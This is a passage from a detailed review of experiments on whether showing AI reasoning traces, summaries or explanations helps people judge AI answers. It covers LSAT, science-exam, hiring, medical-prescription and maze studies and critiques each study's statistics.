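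To test the idea, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect passes through another. Here the question was whether displayed reasoning made the chat more enjoyable, and whether people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Both kinds of reasoning raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations. With trust held constant, each standard deviation of enjoyment went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. The indirect effect is the product:

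0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

or about a seventh of one problem. The full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group, so enjoyment accounts for roughly a fifth of that gap. Much of the rest simply reflects the lower score. For summaries, the researchers report that enjoyment accounted for the whole effect, but the summary group did not overestimate significantly more than the answer-only group in the first place.

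The same calculation for trust gave no significant indirect effect, and the researchers conclude that enjoyment matters more. But trust and enjoyment were correlated at 0.65, and trust did have an indirect effect when the researchers tested it alone. The analysis is therefore only limited evidence about which matters more.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers assigned the interfaces at random, but they could not randomise how much people enjoyed the experience. Participants rated the experience after finishing the problems, and those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

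Enjoyment is also a poor measure of fluency. The enjoyment scale measured how interesting, exciting and novel participants found the chat. Another scale in the same questionnaire measured clarity, efficiency and ease of use, which are closer to fluency, but the mediation analysis did not include it.

Full traces may be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a 2025 study of DeepSeek R1, people rated full traces as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding, and found summaries and post-hoc explanations easier. Full traces and summaries scored almost the same on enjoyment, though, so ease of reading was probably not the main cause. The novelty of watching a model reason might explain the enjoyment better.

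### Overestimation without AI

People also overestimate their scores when they work without AI. An earlier study, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), gave people 20 LSAT problems. In its second experiment, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 had no AI. The ChatGPT group solved 13.3 problems on average and thought they had solved 17.1, while the group without AI solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems, so ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount.

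People seem to overestimate themselves on hard logic problems in general, so the overestimation in the 2026 experiment may not have come from the displayed reasoning or from AI, though the reasoning did not correct it.

In the first of the 2024 experiments, participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). In 2026, the same was true of people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI (0.18).

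One reason may be that people seldom questioned the system. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a notice about the earlier study, most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. When people in the first experiment described how they had used it, 59% gave accounts that the researchers classed as showing high trust, such as copying in the question and accepting the reply.

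### Short explanations of every option

A smaller experiment on similar problems found a large benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT problems, each with an answer from ChatGPT-5. Six of the answers were right. The students were in four groups of 20 and earned money for each problem they solved.

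| | Answer only | Model's explanations | Expert's explanations | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| Problems solved | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations solved significantly more problems than any other group. The explanations helped them both accept right answers and replace wrong ones with the correct option. The probabilities were less useful, partly because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

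The model had written one or two sentences on how each of the four options related to the argument in the question. A reader could compare the options and notice that the case for a rejected one was stronger. A trace or summary that leads to a single answer makes this comparison harder. That could explain why Cohen and colleagues found a benefit and the 2026 trace experiment did not, but the participants, problems and payments also differed. With groups of 20, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

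The same paper found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people worked out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better, though the visual puzzles also involved different models.

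### Finding planted errors in six formats

Lim and colleagues found that the layout of the reasoning can also affect whether people notice a mistake in it. They planted wrong calculations or false premises in reasoning shown in six formats. Their 50 participants came from university classes, and the problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several passages. The researchers required GPT-5 to answer each problem correctly in every format, and only 27 of 140 candidate problems qualified.

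Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with sound reasoning and some with an error. The table gives the number of cases behind each result. The scale in the last column is reversed, so 5 means people would definitely check the reasoning before using it.

| Format | Named most helpful (of 50) | Errors noticed | Right step identified | False alarms | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Would check it (1 to 5) |
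|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 4.16 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 3.56 |
| Majority answer from several runs | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 3.70 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 3.36 |
| List of subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 3.54 |
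| Reusable template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 3.52 |

People noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format. The formats differed more in how often people could identify the faulty step. Among those who picked a step, 95% were right with plain step-by-step text and 57% with a plan (p ≈ 0.004 in a simple test). But people did almost as well with subproblems as with plain text, so adding structure does not always make errors harder to locate.

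The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The rate was 21% with subproblems and 8% with plain text, but these were only five cases and two, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The high detection rates are partly due to the study's design. The researchers asked people to look for errors, and anyone who saw six versions of the same solution could notice that one contained a different number. The reasoning was also short, averaging about four steps. In the LSAT experiment, one participant described responses as "so incredibly long" that reading them thoroughly would take too much time.

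### Preferred formats and willingness to check

The plan format was the most popular overall but among the worst for locating errors. It led by only two votes, and plain step-by-step text tied for second. People were partly right about what helped them. Asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 chose plain text, more than chose any other format. Preference and performance differed more clearly for the subproblems format, which 16 people chose as the best for evaluating a solution critically, although it had the highest rate of false alarms.

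A plan also clarified the reasoning less than might be expected. In 40% of responses to that format, people could not identify a step where the reasoning changed approach, even though the text moved from stating a plan to carrying it out.

People were 0.5 to 0.8 points less willing to check when they saw one of the five longer formats than when they saw the direct answer. The plan format had the lowest score, but the differences among the five longer formats were small compared with the variation between people. The study asked people how willing they were to check, but did not measure whether they did.

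Format may matter little when the answer is easy to verify. *ReTrace* (2025) compared a raw trace with two interactive diagrams of the same kind of reasoning. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace, 16 of 18 with a timeline and 17 of 18 with a diagram of nested blocks.

The errors that Lim and colleagues planted were also visible statements, which a reader could check against the problem. Missing steps are harder to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers removed steps from reasoning about moral scenarios and also added contradictions and made-up details. People did not reliably catch the missing steps, which were also the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

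## Reasoning shown for science problems that users cannot check

Lim and colleagues planted errors in short solutions that most readers could follow. But people often consult a chatbot because they can't answer a question themselves, and then they can judge its reasoning only by how it reads. Palod and colleagues tested this situation with science problems from entrance exams. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support that conclusion for traces, which did about as well as two-sided arguments.

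### How the experiment worked

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates without specialist knowledge through Prolific and put about 25 in each of five groups. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the Joint Entrance Examination, which selects students for India's engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

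One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The summary and each argument could be up to 250 words long.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
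| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Gap between the two (points) | 6 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Correct judgements | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| False trust | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |

### What false trust leaves out

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p is the share of right answers, and people accept right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then

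false trust = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When half the answers are right, this becomes b/(a + b). With answers only, it is 54.2/(60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%.

False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. It was lower among people who saw the full trace because they accepted more right answers, though they accepted wrong answers just as often. People who read an argument for the answer accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58% against 54%), yet their false trust was lower. A designer who looked only at false trust would wrongly count this as an improvement in safety.

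*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more balanced measure. It sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader would have judged it correctly without a justification. The score is the average, across the groups, of the share of answers that readers judge correctly when they see the justification. A reader who believes every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is, and a perfect judge scores 1. The second criterion separates justifications that help with difficult cases from those that accompany answers readers could judge without them.

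Palod and colleagues' experiment balances right and wrong answers, so its accuracy figures are much like this score without the second division. Traces and two-sided arguments tie on accuracy.

### Whether traces only persuaded people

A display that merely persuades should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers together. The argument for the answer comes closest to this pattern, raising acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It therefore seems to have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as the two-sided arguments did.

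In Palod and colleagues' table, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone. Summaries had the same result by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided arguments did.

People shown two-sided arguments accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, at 47%. They and the answer-only group each accepted 110 of 192 answers overall. Of those, 45 were wrong in the two-sided group and 52 in the answer-only group, a difference of only seven answers.

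The researchers compared every other group with the two-sided group, using a regression that accounted for differences between people and problems. Two results about judgements were significant. People shown only the answer had lower odds of judging it correctly (p = 0.032), and people shown the one-sided argument had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). These were two of 15 comparisons, and neither would remain significant after correcting for that number.

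A direct comparison of the percentages in the same paper is less favourable. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided arguments could have anywhere from a 2.6-point loss to a 17-point gain in accuracy. The regression's margins of error are also about a quarter narrower than those calculated simply from the number of responses, which is odd because allowing for several judgements by the same person normally widens them.

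People shown traces and people shown two-sided arguments did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.93) or in how often they accepted wrong answers (p = 0.14) or right ones (p = 0.07). The regression doesn't compare traces with the answer alone. A simple test of that comparison gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in right answers accepted and about 0.14 for the rise in accuracy. So the experiment offers some evidence that traces helped people recognise right answers, and no evidence that they led people to accept more wrong ones. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

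### What readers already knew

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it also gave their own answer first. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
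| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best when they saw nothing else, probably because they only had to compare two answers. But the first row is based on very few judgements, and its 61.5% could be 8 out of 13.

The last row is closest to the situation the researchers wanted to study, and there the full trace did slightly better than two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for lay users partly because false trust was lower with them than with summaries, but in this row it was slightly lower still with full traces (43.9%, against 45.9% for two-sided arguments). A two-point difference between groups this small doesn't justify recommending either over the other.

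### The explanations people found helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached it. For full traces, 56.5% of responses were positive, compared with 64.0% for summaries, 72.4% for two-sided arguments and 83.0% for one-sided arguments. Full traces were rated lowest even though they were the only texts that had played a part in producing the answers. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards.

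The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers in each case.

| | Right accepted, text helpful | Wrong accepted, text helpful | Right accepted, text unhelpful | Wrong accepted, text unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| Argument for | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

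When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. People in the trace group distinguished right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. They took an unhelpful trace as a reason to reject the answer, and did so more often when the answer was wrong. A trace that wanders or breaks off may give even a lay reader some warning. An interface that makes the trace smoother to read might remove that warning, which could be why people who saw summaries accepted right and wrong answers at more similar rates.

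The pattern reversed with two-sided arguments. People told correct answers from incorrect ones well when they found the arguments helpful, and not at all when they didn't. In both cases the direction of cause is uncertain, because people rated the text after making their judgement. Someone might call the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

### Arguments for and against an answer

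One problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI correctly chose the first of four options. The argument for this answer set out the method. The argument against it listed mistakes that someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution or getting a sign wrong, but didn't identify any that the AI had made. When an answer is wrong, the opposing argument can point to a real mistake. A reader who can't follow the mathematics might still notice whether an objection is specific, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

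Si and colleagues had tried a similar approach in a 2023 experiment on checking factual claims. One group of 16 people read two paragraphs by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Unlike Palod and colleagues' participants, they did not see which side the AI favoured.

Accuracy rose from 35% with the ordinary one-sided explanation to 56% with both arguments on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong. It fell from 87% to 73% on claims where that explanation was right. Both differences were significant. Two-sided arguments were not significantly better than the Wikipedia paragraphs in either case.

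People became less accurate because GPT-3.5 could generate convincing arguments for false claims. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he was fifth. The supporting paragraph repeated the false ranking as if it came from the evidence, and some participants believed it.

At other times, GPT-3.5 failed to argue the side it was given, so both paragraphs reached the same verdict. This agreement accounted for about 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgements. Part of the benefit in 2023 therefore depended on this weakness. A model that argued better would give readers fewer of these clues, though it might also find more real mistakes.

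By Si and colleagues' figures, two-sided arguments lead to more correct judgements than one-sided explanations when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. Palod and colleagues' figures put the limit at about 64%. Most current tools are right more often than that on everyday questions, so two-sided arguments make most sense where accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Traces lead to more correct judgements than two-sided arguments once the AI is right about half the time.

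An argument against an answer is also limited by the objections the model can produce. Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters to test ways of making errors easier to spot. Errors became easier to spot when the raters received new information, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same mathematics problem or an outside fact-check. Rewording the justification or adding wording that matched the model's confidence did not help.

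The same raters found errors harder to spot in the justifications of more accurate models. Training a model on people's preferences also made errors harder to spot. The raters caught 72% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they had accepted without a justification when they saw justifications from a small open-weight model before this training, and 60% when they saw its justifications afterwards. The raters agreed only moderately with human judges, so these results suggest a risk for human readers but don't measure it.

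### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

Moral questions are also hard to check, since no calculation or source settles them, but readers usually have their own opinion. *Critical or Compliant?* used such questions to study how people respond to flawed reasoning. Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers saw one picture with a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound, lacked a step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The researchers also randomly varied the tone, with words such as "perhaps" in a hedged version and "without doubt" in a confident one.

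The table shows how often participants judged that the reasoning contained an error, split by whether the verdict matched the human annotators' label for the scene.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict conflicted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The researchers conclude that people examine reasoning less closely when they agree with the outcome, but the verdict mostly changed people's general readiness to find fault. When the verdict was right, people reported fewer errors and also raised fewer false alarms. The gap in error reports between contradictory and sound reasoning was similar, at 51 points with a matching verdict and 55 with a conflicting one. The false alarms are also debatable, because reasoning that leads to a verdict most people reject may well deserve suspicion.

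Tone had a smaller effect. People reported an error 50% of the time with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. The drop with confident wording was significant and largest for missing steps. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed.

These averages seem to include cases with sound reasoning, since they are far below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw. If so, confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as real detections. The result shows that a confident tone makes people less likely to object, but not that it makes them worse at recognising flaws.

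By contrast, in Sun and colleagues' experiment on factual questions, expressions of certainty changed how many answers people accepted. People may rely on tone more when they have no opinion about the answer, as with an unfamiliar fact, than when they already have a moral opinion.

Participants who missed a planted flaw trusted the system almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7). Those who noticed the flaw averaged 1.99. Noticing a flaw may lower trust, but people who distrust AI may also look harder for flaws.

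Missing steps are hard to notice partly because a reader has to know which steps an argument needs. In Lim and colleagues' study, participants agreed only weakly on which step led most directly to an answer, even though the solutions were short. Readers may also assume, sometimes correctly, that a missing step was too obvious to state.

AI checkers had the same difficulty. Six models caught between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. In a separate test, telling an AI judge to look for missing premises raised its detection rate to 90%, but the judge then also found fault with half of the sound reasoning.

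### Readers who can do the mathematics

The effect of displayed reasoning differs when readers know enough to check the answer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so the justifications probably made little difference to people who could work on the problems themselves.

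Layout can matter more when the task is to find a faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions to grade-school word problems. Some students read the solutions as plain text, while others used interactive versions that colour-matched numbers to those in the problem and presented the solution as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram.

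| | Plain text | Highlighted steps | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

Students did significantly better with all three interactive versions than with plain text, both at judging whether a solution was correct and at finding the faulty step. But nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the first task. The results for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because a student can't find it just by being suspicious. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy, faulty steps and time, so at least some of them are probably misprints.

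The interactive versions made it easier for students to compare each number with the problem, which helps someone who can redo the arithmetic, but they gave students no new evidence about the answer. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not have checked an integral this way.

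## Displayed reasoning in hiring and diagnosis decisions

Someone who can't check a model's reasoning may still know something relevant that the model doesn't. For example, a manager who has interviewed a job candidate has to weigh that impression against advice based only on the CV. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how displayed reasoning affects such decisions. People who saw the reasoning agreed with the model more often and gained slightly less from what they alone knew. In an experiment with medical students, explanations helped when the AI's advice was right and did harm when it was wrong.

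### The hiring experiment

In the preregistered experiment, 752 people from Prolific acted as hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting the candidate. The model never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so before the second half.

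The correct decisions came from a logistic model, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The weighted ratings were

1.0 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit.

Two extra points of fit could therefore make up for three fewer points of education. Participants did not know the weights and had to infer what mattered from ten past hiring decisions. The model received the same ten decisions without the fit ratings. Two of the past candidates had identical education and experience, but only one got the job. Personality fit may have made the difference, but the model could not detect this without the ratings. The researchers chose the weights so that the model would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

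Participants first decided on each candidate without help, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. Each correct decision earned 7.5 cents, and participants did not learn which decisions were correct. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, with about 250 people in each group.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
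|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement (points) | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gain in accuracy from first half to second (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In the second half, both kinds of reasoning significantly raised agreement (p < 0.001). The gain in accuracy was also significantly smaller in both groups, though the result for brief reasoning (p = 0.042) would not be significant after correcting for two comparisons.

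These effects amount to a few percentage points. Four points of agreement is less than one candidate in 20, and the gap between gains of 18.2 and 15.0 points is about two thirds of a candidate in 20. People who saw extensive reasoning still kept more than four fifths of the gain, so "crowds out" in the paper's title is a strong term for the loss.

Agreement with the model, which Chen and colleagues call trust, is a measure of reliance. It includes cases where people had already reached the model's decision on their own. The researchers also do not report agreement separately for right and wrong advice.

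### What the design rules out

Everyone made a first decision without the advice, so anchoring cannot explain this result. In anchoring, people who see advice before forming a view may use it as their starting point and adjust too little. The researchers had also told participants that the model had not considered personality fit, so a mistaken assumption that it had cannot explain their reliance on it either.

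The researchers also controlled for waiting time. The group without reasoning saw a message that the AI was thinking, which stayed up for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. The difference between this group and the brief-reasoning group is therefore not due to extra time to think.

Uncertainty about how much fit matters could still explain the result. With only ten examples to learn from, someone might notice a poor fit rating but not know whether it should outweigh strong experience. A fluent argument about experience could then sway their decision.

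The gain in accuracy measures harm only indirectly. It is the second-half score minus the first-half score, so a better first half shrinks it even if the second half stays the same. Chen and colleagues say displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people had no extra knowledge and did well to follow the model. If extensive reasoning raised first-half accuracy by one point, for instance, it lowered second-half accuracy by 2.2 points, not 3.2.

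### Reasoning rewritten to support the decision

Chen and colleagues say that model reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of doubt, which might help users judge the advice. But their participants saw a version with most of these removed. The original reasoning was too long to read in a reasonable time, so the researchers prompted a language model to rewrite it as three reasons supporting the decision. They also asked it to write in the first person and sound as if it was still working things out, although the decision had already been made.

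In one example, a candidate is rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. According to the text, the company had rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education, had hired people with so little education only when they had the highest experience rating, and had turned down similar candidates. The text doesn't mention that past decisions were inconsistent or that other information might matter.

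Giving only the first reason, as the brief version did, raised agreement about as much as giving all three. This surprised the researchers, because studies of persuasion generally find that more elaborate arguments work better. One plausible reason may have been enough for a recommendation based on only two ratings.

The results apply more to one-sided reasoning summaries than to full traces, which might preserve expressions of doubt. Participants also could not tell the model about a candidate's personality and ask it to reconsider, as a ChatGPT user could. The fit rating was useful by design, but a real manager's impression of a candidate may be a poor guide.

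### Explanations for medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student decided 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The paper calls these diagnostic decisions, although the cases were prescription scenarios with five options to choose from.

For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the options according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time. Half of the students also saw a short explanation of the advice, similar to those in the experiments on factual questions. Accuracy here is the probability students gave the right option after seeing the advice.

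| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference (points) | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Students gave the advice too much weight even without explanations, and slightly more with them. By Bayes' rule, a student who is 30% sure of an option should become about 82% sure after a source that is right 73% of the time recommends it. Students tended to shift further toward the advice than this rule justifies. When the advice was wrong, they changed their answers as if the model were right 76% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. When it was right, the figures were 84% and 88%.

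### The break-even point

By the same reasoning as in the example with 100 answers, explanations raise average accuracy when more than 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, of the advice is right. The model's advice was right 73% of the time, so the average benefit is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 3.3 points.

The 44% estimate of the break-even point is rough, since combining the extremes of the two margins of error gives anything from 19% to 62%. It is still better than the estimate of about 52% implied by the summary of an earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, which gives effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points. The main results table in that draft already had +6.3 and −4.9, as in the later version.

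### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives gains and losses equal weight. If a point lost to wrong advice matters k times as much as a point gained from right advice, the break-even share becomes

4.9k / (6.3 + 4.9k).

For explanations to be worthwhile, the model must be right more than 61% of the time if losses matter twice as much as gains, 70% if they matter three times as much, and 80% if they matter five times as much. For a model that is right 73% of the time, explanations stop being worthwhile when losses matter about 3.5 times as much as gains. The calculation treats all wrong options alike, though one wrong drug may fail to help and another may be dangerous.

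A change in probability also doesn't always change the treatment. A student whose confidence in the right drug rises from 70% to 95% adds 25 points to the accuracy measure but would prescribe the same drug.

The average also hides a large difference between students whose first answer was right and those whose first answer was wrong.

| First answer | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation | Break-even share |
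|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 96% |
| Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 9% |

Students who started with the right answer had almost nothing to gain from an explanation and a lot to lose, like the hiring managers who had information the model lacked. The reverse was true for students who started with a wrong answer. A tool cannot separate the two groups without already having the right answer. The model was probably right more often on cases that students found easy, so students who started with the right answer may have received wrong advice less than 27% of the time.

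The form of the advice mattered too. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the model's probabilities.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Single recommendation with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Explanations lowered students' accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points when shown with probabilities and by 3.1 points when shown with a single recommendation. The break-even share is about 52% with probabilities and 32% with a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that combining probabilities with explanations produces the most dangerous overreliance. Their figures do not support this, because students who saw both were more accurate on wrong advice than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. Probabilities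 had made students more cautious, and explanations removed most of that caution.

### Who should see explanations

Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only to less competent users, which they estimate would produce a 43% larger gain than showing them to everyone. That estimate seems mistaken because it uses a gain of 4.7 points, which applies only to the half of students who would still see explanations. Averaged over all students, the gain is about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from showing explanations to everyone.

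The dollar estimates are also unreliable. The researchers assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 for every error, whatever its consequences. With those inputs, a gain of 3.3 points would be worth about $182 billion, but the paper reports $1.82 billion.

Other medical experiments suggest that the break-even share depends on the users and the task. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. If correct explanations really had no benefit, showing explanations would lower average accuracy for any model that was sometimes wrong.

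Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with experienced primary care doctors on skin conditions. Explanations from a language model made lay people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, while the doctors benefited either way. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the study, Xu says the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. A student can pick the right option without being sure why, and may give it up more easily than an experienced doctor would, which may reconcile these results with the large losses among students whose first answer was right.

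Xu and colleagues also found that when both groups saw the AI's suggestion first, they did worse on the cases it got wrong. The hiring managers and the students in Wuhan always gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Chat users can ask without first deciding on an answer, so wrong advice may do more harm in ordinary use than it did in these two experiments.

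## What it costs users to check an answer

Chat users can accept an answer in a second, while checking it may take several minutes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this difference in effort explains much overreliance. Their maze experiments are the main evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance.

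### Weighing effort against gain

Someone who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort each option takes against what they might gain, often without being aware of it. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

A simplified version of this account fits in one line. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error and lead to the right answer, V the value of avoiding the error, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

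q·d·V > c.

If one answer in 20 is wrong and an error would cost the user $10, even a perfect check is worth only 50 cents on average. Skipping it may be sensible, though the user will then miss some errors. Users have less reason to check a better model because it makes fewer errors. In the car experiment, showing a figure in red gave users more reason to check that particular figure. However, users have to guess how likely an error is and how much it would cost them, and a fluent wrong answer can make both hard to judge.

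The account also suggests why many earlier explanations failed. In one experiment, people answered reading-comprehension questions with the help of an AI's written arguments. Judging the arguments took about as much effort as reading the passage, so people had little reason to bother with them.

### The maze experiments

Participants from Prolific had to find which of four exits led out of a maze that measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path, either as a red line through the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

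The first two studies compared these displays among 510 people. In a later study, 114 people worked on hard mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, which are shown in the table as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means people accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% range |
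|---|---|---|---|
| Red path versus suggestion only | Easy | 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
| Red path versus suggestion only | Medium | 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| Red path versus suggestion only | Hard | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Red path versus written directions | Medium | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Red path versus written directions | Hard | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| 50-cent bonus versus 1-cent bonus | Hard | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

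On the hard mazes, people shown the red path accepted far fewer wrong exits than people given only a suggestion. The odds ratio was 0.18, so if people with only a suggestion accepted half of the wrong exits, people with the path would accept about 15%. In an exploratory analysis, the path also raised overall accuracy on these mazes. Written directions contained the same information but worked no better than a suggestion alone, because following them took about as much effort as solving the maze.

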